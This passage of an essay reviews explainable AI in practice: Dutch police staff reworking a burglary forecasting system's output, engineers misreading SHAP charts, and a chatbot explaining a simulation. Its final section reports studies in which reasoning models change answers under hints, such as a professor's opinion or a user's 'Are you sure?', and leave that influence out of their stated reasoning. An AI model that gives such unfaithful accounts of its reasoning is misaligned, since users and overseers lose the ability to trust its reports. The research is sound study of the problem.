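Fred, an intelligence officer (all names in the study are pseudonyms), explained why this was important. If a forecast reflected many past crimes in the area, he could suggest more patrols, but if it reflected the residents' wealth, the police should warn them to improve their locks. Knowing the reason for a forecast would therefore have changed what the police did, whereas Sepsis Watch's developers could argue that knowing the reason for a score wouldn't change the treatment.

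Without this information, the staff looked for reasons in the police databases. One of them, Eva, admitted that how the forecasts came about technically "might be a guess", but said that past data offered "quite some reasons". Garfinkel's students had found reasons for random advice with much less information. Someone with years of crime reports could probably explain a burglary forecast for Monday afternoon, and might have found reasons just as easily if the forecast had been for Tuesday.

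The staff found a possible flaw in how CAS timed burglaries. When residents came home to find they had been burgled, the report might give the time as 08:00 to 18:00. The staff concluded that CAS counted such a burglary as happening at 08:00, which would explain why it so often forecast burglaries in the morning. They suggested another method, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".

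Eventually, the staff asked their local IT desk for an Excel tool that analysed past crimes, using a weighted average of the times when they could have happened. It made no predictions, but the staff could see how it arrived at its results. They based their advice on this tool and their own judgement, and sometimes checked afterwards whether CAS's predictions matched. Waardenburg and her colleagues call the staff curators at this stage, because they chose what the managers saw.

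The table follows the Monday forecast through the three stages. The second row uses details that staff added to burglary forecasts in general. The third row draws on Waardenburg's field notes, which compare the results of the staff's own tool with a set of CAS forecasts that included burglary on Monday from 12:00 to 16:00.

| Stage | What staff could tell a manager | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
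| Messenger | Burglary, Monday, 12:00 to 16:00, in a named neighbourhood | CAS |
| Interpreter | The same forecast, with a note that the area has mainly student houses with outdated locks, and perhaps the name of a suspect | CAS, police records and conversations with officers |
| Curator | Nothing about Monday; burglaries have tended to happen on Tuesday from 13:00 to 14:00, twice on Thursday and just after midnight on Sunday | The staff's own tool |

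The interpreter's version is the most helpful to read, but also the most misleading as an explanation. It suggests that CAS coloured the square because of the locks or the suspect, when CAS had no data on either. The curator's version is easier to justify because the staff could show which past burglaries it was based on. Waardenburg doesn't report which of the two sets of times was more accurate.

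### Could the data scientists have explained a forecast?

Waardenburg and colleagues attribute the shift to an "impassable knowledge boundary" between the staff and the machine learning. But CAS used logistic regression, one of the easier techniques to explain. It multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results and converts the total, *z*, into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e^−z).

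Suppose an average square has a total of −3, which gives a probability of about 5%. In another square, recent burglaries add 2, nearby burglaries add 1, house prices add 0.5 and everything else subtracts 0.5. This brings the total to 0 and the probability to 50%. The top three variables for this square are recent burglaries, nearby burglaries and house prices. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with 47 variables.

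The list would have had limits. When variables rise and fall together, as house prices and household types may do, their relative weights can be arbitrary. A high weight for house prices also wouldn't prove that burglars were choosing expensive houses. Still, the list would have helped Fred distinguish a forecast that relied on past crime from one that relied on demographics.

The data scientists said the CAS algorithm "did not easily display why something was predicted" and that its reasoning probably went beyond human reasoning. Waardenburg accepts that the amount of data and the number of forecasts made CAS opaque in practice, even to the data scientists, but she also calls it a relatively simple learning algorithm. An article in the trade publication Computable counted CAS among police applications with no AI component.

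How the work was organised probably mattered at least as much as the mathematics. The data scientists worked in a different building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and thought they could and should produce their forecasts away from daily police work. When an intelligence officer reported that CAS was forecasting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, the lead developer insisted the place was a parking area.

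### How the staff gained influence

As the staff's explanations improved, managers gave them about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings to present their advice. The station won a national award after burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg notes that the fall could have had other causes, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime.

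One manager, Harry, expected a recommendation to be useful because he assumed that people "knowledgeable about CAS" had thought about it. The staff's authority came partly from their supposed understanding of a system that they couldn't inspect and later stopped relying on. Managers looked at their phones during the staff's presentations and then usually followed the advice. The staff eventually reduced their advice to one slide with no sources. The head of intelligence wanted to keep the choice of tools "away from police management", who he thought just needed a clear recommendation.

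The managers continued to cite the forecasts. In an email, they said they were sending a specialised team to an area for two weeks "based on the home and car burglary predictions".

The staff made police work more accountable in Garfinkel's sense. A patrol officer with a suspect's description and a reason to watch certain houses could understand the assignment and explain it to a colleague. Patrol officers also had to account for following the advice. One said that officers used to be told only that burglary was more likely in a certain area, but now they had to report at the end of a shift that they had been there.

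But the staff also hid where the advice came from. A manager who had to justify a deployment might have cited a forecast that had played no part in it. This would have satisfied organisational accountability, since colleagues regarded acting on CAS as the proper way to decide, but the justification would have been false, and anyone investigating a bad decision would have started by examining the wrong tool.

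### For and against such intermediaries

The police had good reasons to have staff review the model's forecasts before patrols acted on them. Staff can learn within hours that a burglar is in custody, while a weekly forecast will be out of date. They can also ask a local officer about a street and drop a forecast that makes no sense. Website voor de politie's *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, a defence from within the police world, stresses that the police team, not the system, decides where officers go. A manager who followed 56 coloured squares without question would probably not have made better decisions.

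However, the staff had no systematic way of learning whether they were rejecting the right forecasts. For example, they removed burglary forecasts for places with no burglaries the week before. Forecasts of this kind are the most useful because they can identify risks that recent crime doesn't reveal, whereas anyone can look up last week's burglaries without a model.

The intermediaries also weakened a safeguard. The data scientists had kept individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but the staff added names and photographs to the forecasts. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen*, his answers to parliamentary questions, justice minister Van Weel (2026) said that CAS's results had never concerned a person or population group. This may be true of the coloured squares, but managers at Waardenburg's station received names and photographs with them.

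### What residents could find out

By June 2024, the Netherlands' public register of government algorithms, the Algorithm Register, had an entry on CAS. The last version of the entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, describes the squares and the two kinds of information the system then used for each type of crime: recent incidents in or around a square, and the number of known suspects living nearby. According to the entry, staff combined the results with other police information to recommend where to send officers.

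This formal account describes the system in general. Residents couldn't learn from it whether CAS had marked their street, whether staff had kept or replaced the forecast, or what staff had added. To use any rights the law gives people affected by automated decisions, a resident would first have to know that a forecast had played a part. Even the managers at the station Waardenburg studied didn't know this.

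Van Weel answered that the police needed separate legal grounds to check an individual and couldn't rely on a risk score alone. Someone the police stopped could therefore ask for the grounds. But he conceded that CAS might have led to closer surveillance of some neighbourhoods, and residents would find it much harder to challenge a decision to patrol their street more often.

The Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2022), examined nine government algorithms, and six failed, including CAS, the police's crime forecasting system. According to ANP's *Politie gestopt met algoritme dat criminaliteit voorspelde*, the auditors thought that heavier checks on some neighbourhoods in the past had probably biased the forecasts. Staff who searched police records to explain a forecast were unlikely to correct such a bias, because the same checks would have put more people and incidents from those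 neighbourhoods into the records.

### Why the police stopped using CAS

The police used CAS nationally from 2017 and abandoned it in December 2025. They told ANP that its operational value was unclear because it had no clear goals or measurable criteria for success. Van Weel added that fixing its shortcomings would have taken more effort than it was worth. The police had already changed the algorithm several times, and after 2022 they no longer used demographic data. They have archived the data, code and documentation, which they will keep for five years and then destroy.

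Van Weel nevertheless maintained that CAS had made a positive contribution in several police teams. Waardenburg's study gives reason to be cautious about such reports, because managers at the station she studied also thought CAS was helping them when their intelligence officers had largely replaced its forecasts. To find out what the system contributed, the police would have needed a record of which forecasts the staff passed on, changed or threw away.

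## Explanation methods as developers use them

The Dutch intelligence officers wanted to know which three variables had contributed most to each crime forecast, but they never found out. Engineers who build such systems can often get this list in minutes, because SHAP and LIME are free to download, so they have had the best chance to use XAI at work. Three studies from 2019 to 2021, before chatbots became widespread, describe how they used it. Later research shows what has changed.

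### Explanations that stayed with the engineers

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools, and they described what they would want from such tools. The other 30 or so came from companies, universities and non-profits, and described how organisations had used local explanations. None of them reported using global explanations outside research.

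Machine-learning engineers were the most common recipients of explanations, which they used to check their models before release. Engineers received the explanations in five of the eight examples that Bhatt and colleagues list. Loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three, and no example lists a borrower or policyholder as a recipient.

One company was building software to detect drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers used saliency maps to check which part of the face had influenced the output. They expected the mouth to influence the output for a smile, but a model for detecting raised cheeks also responded to the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers might not have noticed this from the error rate alone. They could check single videos this way, but they had 100 million frames, and averaging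 the maps produced nothing meaningful.

Organisations gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept identifying the same few unusual drivers for different customers. Counterfactual explanations could describe impossible changes. Some organisations worried that explanations might reveal private data.

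Explanations also often disagreed with experts in the field, whose judgement most organisations treated as the standard. A company that worked with lenders found that LIME's explanations did not fit human intuition, and preferred Shapley values, the averages that SHAP calculates. Choosing a method this way is risky, because a strange explanation may be unfaithful but may also accurately describe a strange model. An engineer who picks the method with the most sensible results could miss a fault in the model.

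Bhatt and colleagues drew many participants from members of one association, the Partnership on AI, so their figures may not be typical of industry. They also use "end user" loosely. Their definition includes anyone who makes a decision with the model's output, such as a loan officer, but their main finding concerns the people affected by the decision. For those people, XAI as actually used fell far short of the promised transparency.

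### How a spike at age 38 came to make sense

Engineers might be expected to read explanations well, since many have the necessary mathematical training. To test this, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted faults in a dataset and asked data scientists to examine it with common explanation tools.

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about the problems they met at work. They then built these problems into a dataset from the 1994 US census and trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one of two tools, chosen at random. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a chart can show each contribution directly. The other five used SHAP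 to explain a more complex model.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38 | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, under two names | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped working hours into broad bands | 3 |
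| Out-of-date data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |

The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Most participants noticed the two problems in the bottom rows, but an experienced data scientist could spot those without studying the charts. The other four problems were faults in the data, and participants noticed them on only 11 of 44 occasions.

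The missing ages show how someone can misread an accurate chart. The numbers in step 2 are invented.

1. Data scientists often fill gaps in a dataset with the average value. The researchers imitated this by replacing the ages of one in ten high earners with 38, the average age.
2. Suppose the data originally included 1,000 people aged 38, of whom 300 were high earners. If the replacement adds another 1,000 high earners, 1,300 of the 2,000 people listed as 38 now earn more than $50,000. The share has risen from 30% to 65%.
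3. A model trained on these records gives people a much higher score if they are exactly 38.
4. The chart shows age along the bottom and each age's contribution to the score up the side. It has a tall spike at 38, which is a faithful explanation of the model.
5. A careful reader asks why income would jump at 38 and drop again at 39. Nothing about ordinary careers explains this, so the next step is to look at the records of the 38-year-olds.

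One participant noticed the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", before deciding that it made sense. Another did investigate, found that a statistical test gave the same result as SHAP for age, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same altered records as the model, so it could not reveal the error.

Like Garfinkel's students, who made sense of random answers, these participants made sense of what they were shown. Unlike those answers, the chart was correct about the model, but the participants mistakenly treated it as evidence about people's incomes.

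### Confidence in charts that few could describe

On average, the 11 participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. To see how common such confidence was, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half the respondents saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

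People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model but were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in any group expressed suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and about two-thirds of all participants leaned towards releasing the model.

Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single person, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart. Many repeated the axis title, "Score" or "Shap value". About half misunderstood the axis completely, often taking the score to be the model's prediction or the person's actual income category.

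Their confidence had some basis, since people who felt they understood the charts also tended to do better on multiple-choice questions, such as which input was the third most important. But a person can rank the bars on a chart without knowing what their length represents. Ranking them may be enough to decide which input to investigate first, but not to tell a customer how much an input mattered.

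Kaur and colleagues also asked how participants would convince a customer that the model was right. One participant, who had seen the normal charts, wrote that the model "correctly considers widowed people to be more likely to earn more", since they were more likely to inherit assets. Another used the rearranged charts to tell an equally confident story about education, work, marriage and race. The charts made the model easier to defend, but they didn't make the defence any sounder. People in organisations give each other accounts like these all the time, and a customer might well have accepted them.

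The tools' reputation helped too. One of the 11 observed participants reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to release the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a similar pattern from user studies of six kinds of explanation chart for biased models, in which better understanding went with lower trust. Participants put the most trust in a chart that ranked second to last for comprehension. Lower trust was the better result because the models were biased.

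### An explanation that suited engineers but not doctors

Henriksen, Enni and Bechmann (2021), in *Situated Accountability*, describe developers who set out to give doctors explanations but mostly used them themselves. Anne Henriksen studied a Scandinavian healthcare AI company of about 30 people, most of them engineers, between late 2018 and early 2020. She was there daily for about six months, assisted one of the development teams and conducted more than 20 in-depth interviews.

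The developers took responsibility seriously in some ways. They had built a detailed log of their development process on their own initiative. But they found published ethical principles of little use, because they thought these dealt with moral dilemmas remote from their work. "A philosopher raises one hundred questions but has no answers," the director complained. The company wanted clear legislation instead.

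Certification mattered more to them, because it brought prestige and access to the market. The company obtained an information security certificate and prepared for another, which it needed to sell medical devices in Europe. But managers treated the preparation as something to finish so that staff could get back to work. The developers found no European guidance on applying the medical standard to AI, and the director said that auditors didn't allow for products whose data kept changing. Henriksen and colleagues warn that such a process could reassure the public without making AI more responsible.

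The developers' plans for explanations changed the most. They intended to show doctors which inputs had influenced their neural network, using layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards through the network from the output. When they observed clinics, they realised that these explanations would give doctors more to read on screen and could take up the time that the system was supposed to save. They also moved away from suggesting diagnoses and towards "microservices", which would automatically start the tests for a likely diagnosis.

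They came to judge an explanation by its purpose, and identified four purposes:

- helping users understand and use the model
- letting users trace results and errors
- helping developers understand, debug and improve the model
- helping auditors assess it

The explanations they had produced were useful for debugging, such as deciding which inputs to use in training, but much less suitable for doctors. The chief engineer gave an example. If pulse and blood pressure always rise and fall together in the training data, the network can ignore blood pressure and predict just as well. If it does, a faithful explanation will give blood pressure no weight. An engineer can infer from this that the model may not need that input, but a doctor might wrongly conclude that the patient's blood pressure doesn't matter.

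A perfectly faithful explanation may be adequate for an engineer but not for a doctor, who needs reasons about the patient, as at Duke. Henriksen and colleagues found that the explanation methods were also too unreliable for clinical use and poorly suited to the setting.

The switch to microservices doesn't remove the need for explanations. If a patient asks why the hospital has taken a blood sample, the doctor may have to explain a test that she didn't order. This is a problem when the test is unpleasant, expensive or unexpected, but not when everyone sees it as routine, which makes it what Procter and colleagues call a natural account. Henriksen and colleagues argue that, since the system ultimately affects patients, developers need stronger incentives to consider them.

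The study covered a single company, and the developers drew their conclusions from their own experiments and observations. It didn't compare doctors who had explanations with doctors who didn't, so it doesn't show whether the developers were right to drop the explanations.

### Industrial practice since 2023

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) review 161 studies published up to August 2025 and find that companies have become more systematic about explanations. Developers mostly improvised in studies from before 2022, but in studies since 2023 companies have explicit goals, formal requirements and internal audits, partly in response to regulation. Some companies ask staff to design explanations with experts in the field. Designers and programme managers often coordinate this work.

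Deng and colleagues add that practitioners may still misread or distrust explanations. At least one of the four studies they cite for this predates 2022, so it is unclear how common misreading is now. Most of the studies in the review relied on interviews, which can show that a company has a procedure for explanations but not whether its engineers can read the charts. Only three included contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two included controlled experiments.

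SHAP and LIME remained popular with specialists in language software. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 of them, from companies and universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. All 15 used methods of this type, but 11 said the methods they used did not meet their needs. Many were explaining classifiers, such as programs that detect hate speech. They considered the usual methods infeasible for large language models because of the models' size and complexity.

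Part of the problem is that methods like SHAP have to run the model repeatedly. Three inputs can be present or absent in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, but 30 words have more than a billion. SHAP samples the combinations, but every run of a large model still takes time and money. It is also less clear what to explain when a language model may write several paragraphs, whereas a classifier produces a score that the method can divide among the inputs. Some of the specialists wanted tools that could handle generated text as well as classification.

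Many developers now build products on language models that they didn't train. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) is an interview study of 19 practitioners who adapt existing models by writing prompts and integrating the models into products. They have to judge qualities of the output that are hard to define and depend on context. A list of influential inputs is less useful to a developer who can only change the prompt than to the engineers with the cheek detector, who could look for ways to make their model ignore the mouth.

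Other specialists avoid the problem by using models simple enough to read directly. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners. Nine used only such models, and another nine combined them with post-hoc methods. But only about a fifth worked in industry, so the results may not reflect what companies do.

### Is debugging a good enough reason?

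An engineer could reply that debugging is a legitimate use of explanations, even if nobody outside the company sees them. Programmers have many tools that the public can't read, and nobody considers this a failure of transparency. Finding and fixing a fault like the one at age 38 benefits everyone the model scores.

Engineers are also well placed to use imperfect explanations because they can check them by changing an input or retraining the model, which a patient can't do. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites evidence that people who understand a model better can be measurably better at debugging it.

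This reply is right that an explanation that helps an engineer correct a model doesn't also have to satisfy a patient. It still has to help the engineer, though, and Kaur's participants missed most of the faults in the data, so a company that uses explanations for debugging should check how many faults its engineers find with them.

Debugging also involves other people, because engineers can't always decide alone what counts as a fault. A cheek detector that responds to the mouth is plainly wrong, but a loan model that responds to age may be doing what its developers trained it to do, and the lender still has to decide whether this is fair and legal. Financial companies told Bhatt and colleagues that internal risk and legal teams reviewed their models before release. Engineers have to give these teams an account of the model that the teams can understand and question, which is a form of organisational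 accountability even if no customer is involved.

The reply is least convincing when a company presents its debugging tools as a service to the public. Dhaini and colleagues classed 13 of their 15 interviewees as using explanations at least partly to justify a model's outputs, for example to win users' trust or to comply with regulations. A chart good enough for debugging may mislead when used to justify outputs, as the blood pressure example shows.

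Debugging could still contribute to accountability in the everyday sense. Henriksen and colleagues suggest that explanations could help developers trace and justify their design choices. To do this, developers would have to record what an explanation showed and what they changed as a result. An investigator could use this record even if the public couldn't understand the original chart.

### Tools, training and deadlines

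Some of these difficulties come from the tools themselves. Kaur and colleagues assigned people to tools at random, and those with the GAM read their charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those with SHAP. The two tools explained different models, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the people using them had similar tasks and tutorials. Designers could fix some of the problems, such as unexplained axis titles and scales that differ from one chart to the next. Slow calculations and misleading weights for related inputs are harder to fix, and training users won't remove them.

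The evidence on training is less clear. All of Kaur's participants had access to a tutorial, but few could describe the charts accurately afterwards. This suggests that a short tutorial isn't enough, but nobody tested a full course. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts better, though this may be partly because people who are good at such work stay in it. Experience didn't always help. The spike in the age chart worried a participant with two months' experience, while one with four years' saw no "red flags" in a chart with rearranged labels.

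None of the three early studies measured the effect of deadlines on developers. Kaur's participants had no product to release, so commercial pressure can't explain their mistakes, although some may have hurried through the survey. The developers at the Scandinavian company worried about the doctors' time, not their own. Deng and colleagues identify limited training and uneven support from employers as persistent barriers, but their evidence comes mainly from practitioners' own reports, which can't include mistakes in reading charts that the practitioners never noticed.

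## Asking a chatbot to explain another AI system

One of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study saw a spike at age 38 on a chart, didn't know why it was there, and accepted it anyway. Unlike a chart, a colleague who knew the data could have answered a question about the spike.

Chatbots based on large language models can answer questions about other AI systems in ordinary language, and anyone who doesn't understand an answer can ask again. In Procter and colleagues' terms, such a conversation could provide situated accounts, whereas a chart provides only a formal one.

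In *Can AI explain AI?*, Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024) gave participants an unfamiliar AI system with a chatbot beside it and found that participants didn't automatically treat the chatbot as a source of explanations. Later experiments on language models suggest a more serious problem, that a chatbot can give a convincing reason for an answer while leaving out what produced it.

### Two AI systems on one screen

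The researchers built both systems themselves. Artemis is a simulation that looks like a game. Hot dogs fall from the sky, and cats move sideways to avoid them. A cat explodes if a hot dog hits it. When all the cats are dead, the program breeds a new generation from the most successful ones, so with the right settings the cats get better at dodging. The score shows how long the cats have survived.

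Users couldn't steer the cats, but they could press a reset button and move four sliders. The researchers chose sliders that varied in how hard they were to understand. Most people can guess what "Population Size" means, "Hotdog Interval" needs some context, "Mutation Rate" refers to the underlying algorithm, and only people who already know the term "Top K" will understand it.

Pythia, the chatbot, appeared next to the simulation on the web page. It ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time. The researchers gave it a description of Artemis and instructed it to help users understand the simulation and to avoid other topics. Depending on the question, their software also gave it source code or particular settings.

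In the summer of 2023, 77 people took part in 29 sessions, six online and 23 in person. They had 10 to 20 minutes to work out the system for themselves. The online sessions were in English, with two people in each, one of whom controlled the mouse. As with Suchman's photocopier users, working in pairs encouraged them to say aloud what they were thinking.

Klowait and colleagues used conversation analysis to study the video recordings. They transcribed speech, typing, gaze and mouse movements, and timed pauses to a tenth of a second. The method relies on people showing how they have understood something by what they do next. The published analysis covers three extracts from the online sessions, chosen to illustrate patterns in the wider recordings. The researchers didn't test how well anyone understood Artemis, compare people who had Pythia with people who didn't, or report how often Pythia's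 answers were correct.

### "So AI plays for cats"

In one extract, a husband and wife watch the simulation, and he has the mouse. She asks him whether the AI plays for the hot dogs or for the cats. He doesn't answer, but moves to the chat window and starts typing with one hand. She looks back at the simulation and says the hot dogs have started winning a lot since he changed something. He deletes his message and types a new one with both hands: "who do you want to be the winner?" She says she doesn't think this is the correct question, but Pythia receives it anyway.

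She wanted to know which side the AI was on, but the typed question asked Pythia for its own preference. Pythia received neither her original question nor her remark about the hot dogs, which might have led to a useful explanation of the settings.

The couple watch the chat window until the answer appears. Pythia replies that it has no preferences as an AI. It adds that the aim of the game is to observe how the cats, "controlled by an AI", get better at avoiding hot dogs over many generations, rather than to find a winner. The wife reads out only the part about the cats and concludes, "so AI plays for cats". Her husband then turns away from the chat.

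Klowait and colleagues see this as a selective use of the answer, since Pythia had just denied having preferences. They found no clear evidence that the couple distinguished Pythia from Artemis. Her conclusion reasonably describes Artemis, which breeds from the cats that do best, but not Pythia. "The AI" could have meant either system from the start, and nothing in the exchange cleared this up. A person sitting beside them who knew the system would probably have asked which AI she meant.

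Two other participants, Wes and Dan, did repair a failure of understanding. After sending Pythia a question, Wes explained the reset button to Dan while they waited. The answer appeared silently while he was still talking, and Dan had to ask him to scroll down. The answer was about mutation, which Dan suggested was "like a randomness factor". Pythia's message ended with a question about whether they understood the role of mutation. Dan read the question aloud, wondered whether they dared to say yes, and laughed. Wes then typed that they understood to some extent and asked Pythia to elaborate.

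Pythia's closing question helped here because it got them to admit that they weren't sure. But Pythia received only the typed request, not Dan's guess, which was roughly right. A teacher who heard the guess could have confirmed it and started from there. The extract ends before the next answer, so we can't tell whether the elaboration helped.

The difficulty was partly technical. Pythia responded only when asked and usually took 10 to 30 seconds, while the cats kept moving and the score kept rising. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, point out that people can now interrupt an AI system mid-response to ask what it means. A chatbot that listened to the conversation might have heard the wife's question and Dan's guess.

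### What people worked out without asking

Faster answers wouldn't have helped another pair, Zoe and Ali, because they didn't ask. They believed that the reset button locked in the slider values. Each time they wanted to try a new setting, they pressed the button, moved all four sliders to the values they wanted as quickly as possible, and waited to see what happened to the score. The button actually restarted the simulation and returned every slider to its default, which is why they had to move the sliders again. After one round of this, Ali exclaimed "oh", and Zoe said, "now it works", although nothing on the screen had changed yet.

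In several other sessions, people moved the mouse or pressed the arrow keys, saw the cats move, and concluded that they were training the cats. Klowait and colleagues compare this to Garfinkel's documentary method of interpretation, which his students used to make sense of random advice. Pythia could have corrected both mistakes if it had the relevant code, but in the extract neither Zoe nor Ali asks it about the button. The researchers conclude that a chatbot becomes an explainer only when people bring it into the conversation as one.

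They also warn against treating the designers' knowledge of the system as privileged. This is good advice for studying how people make sense of a machine. It helps us see that Zoe and Ali had a sensible procedure, even if their idea of the button was wrong, because restarting the simulation for each new setting is a fair way to compare scores. But someone who wants to control an AI system needs to know whether the arrow keys do anything, and the source code is a more reliable guide to that than the user's impression.

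### Explanation as joint work

Four of the five researchers belonged to TRR 318, a German research centre that studies explanation as something both sides produce together, which it calls co-construction. The centre's glossary, *Sprache für die Beschreibung von Erklärprozessen*, defines co-construction as a process in which the partners negotiate what needs explaining and what kind of understanding they are aiming for, each building on and modifying the other's contributions.

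Suppose the nurse from the earlier hospital example asks why a patient's risk score is 40 and learns that it is mostly because of four recent admissions. She realises that she can't do anything about those, and that she needs to know whether more home nursing would help. Nobody could have given her that explanation at the start, because she hadn't yet worked out her question.

Monitoring and scaffolding keep a conversation like this on course. Monitoring means watching the other person for signs of understanding or confusion. Scaffolding means giving temporary help that fits what the other person can already do, and reducing it as they manage more on their own. Mathur and Desai illustrate what happens without them in a scenario where a student gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times and a tutoring program gives her the same correct explanation each time. She can do the arithmetic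 but is misreading which term to isolate first, and a human tutor would have tried something else by the third attempt.

Pythia asked Wes and Dan whether they understood, and it could answer their request for more detail. But it could monitor them only through what they typed.

If both sides produce an explanation together, its content alone doesn't determine whether it counts as one. Albert, Buschmeier and colleagues (2023) argue in *What "counts" as explanation in social interaction?* that XAI methods appear to offer context-free solutions, which may not match what users regard as a proper explanation. For people, explaining is a social action. The wife in the first extract treated half a sentence of Pythia's general description as the answer to her question, so for her it counted as an explanation of whose side the AI was on, whatever Pythia's designers had intended.

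Albert and colleagues proposed to study recordings of people using AI in many everyday settings. Horizon's *What counts as explanation in social interaction?*, a short announcement of the paper, describes the aim as encouraging critical reflection on XAI's technical concept of explanation rather than finding a measure that works everywhere. This aim suits the argument, but without a common measure it is hard to show that one chatbot explains better than another, or better than a chart.

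Ethnomethodologists have so far studied other aspects of AI more than explanation. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk et al., 2024) reviewed 53 publications in ethnomethodology and conversation analysis. The settings included play, everyday life, set tasks and partly experimental situations, and some participants were children, older people or people with disabilities. The studies centred on how people open and close an interaction, how miscommunication arises, and what people do without words.

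The reviewers counted a technology as AI if the study presented it in a role that people normally fill, such as a driver, a tutor or someone answering the telephone. This definition includes robots and voice assistants but would probably exclude many systems that XAI researchers want to explain, such as a program that scores patients in the background. We therefore know more about how people deal with a robot's misunderstandings than about how they get a reason for a score. The field is also small, and Albert and Mlynář each worked on both the review and the 2023 paper, so agreement between the two publications isn't independent support.

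### Can a machine take part in communication?

Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, also want explanations to be more like dialogue, but they start from a different sociological theory. They base their approach to XAI on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that communication combines information, utterance and understanding.

- Information is what the explainer selects from everything that could be reported about the model.
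- Utterance is the form it takes, such as a chart or a sentence.
- Understanding is what the recipient makes of it, which includes misunderstanding.

In the couple's exchange, the information was that an AI controlled the cats and that they improved, the utterance was a paragraph in a chat window, and the understanding was "so AI plays for cats". On Luhmann's view, the woman constructed this idea from what she read rather than receiving it from Pythia.

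For Keenan and Sokol, understanding an explanation also depends on the social system in which someone reads it. Law is concerned with what is legal and science with what is true, so a lawyer and a scientist can need different things from the same output. An explanation succeeds if people in that setting can accept or reject it with enough confidence to carry on, even if they don't understand it perfectly. This is close to organisational accountability, although Luhmann's theory is much more abstract than Garfinkel's and explains less about how people achieve it in practice.

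Klowait and colleagues think that whether a chatbot is a participant depends on how people treat it at the time, whereas Keenan and Sokol hold that a computer can select and present information but can't understand anything, so it can only simulate communication. I think both views can be right, because they answer different questions. The couple's behaviour shows that they found Pythia worth consulting, but not that it understood them.

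Keenan and Sokol add that communication with an explainer is one-sided because the explainer can't "change its mind". That is true of a saliency map, but chatbots often change their answers when a user objects. It then matters whether the chatbot mentions the objection in its stated reason.

### Hints that the stated reasons leave out

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this along with several other influences. They were mainly interested in reasoning models, which companies train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The experiment used multiple-choice exam questions and worked like this:

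1. The researchers asked a model a question and recorded its answer. In one example, the question was which culture was known as the temple-mound builders, and the model correctly chose "Mississippian".
2. They asked again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was "Hohokam".
3. They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. A second language model read the reasoning and judged whether it described the hint's influence. Merely repeating the hint didn't count.

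One response to the temple-mound question did describe the professor's influence, stating that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that "I should respect the professor's choice". Another didn't mention the professor and stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders. A reader of the second response would think the model had relied on a fact about archaeology.

The table shows how often the reasoning described the influence of each hint.

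| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the "correct" option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The user doubts the answer and asks, "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

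Reasoning models did much better than the others. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's equivalent model without reasoning training. Models change their answers for no obvious reason in about 1% to 5% of cases, so even perfectly faithful reasoning might score below 100%.

The last row matters most for conversation. Repair usually begins when people say they doubt an explanation. If a chatbot changes its answer because the user objected but presents the change as the result of rethinking the subject, the user may take it as independent confirmation that they were right.

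These models are now old, and results from 2026 are higher but vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. In more than 10,000 cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A different way of classifying the same responses gave an average of 82.6%, so the figures depend partly on who or what judges the responses.

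Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers for words related to the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. This goes beyond the evidence, since a word search is crude and the models had only been asked to pick an option. But either way, someone who read only the answer would usually miss the hint.

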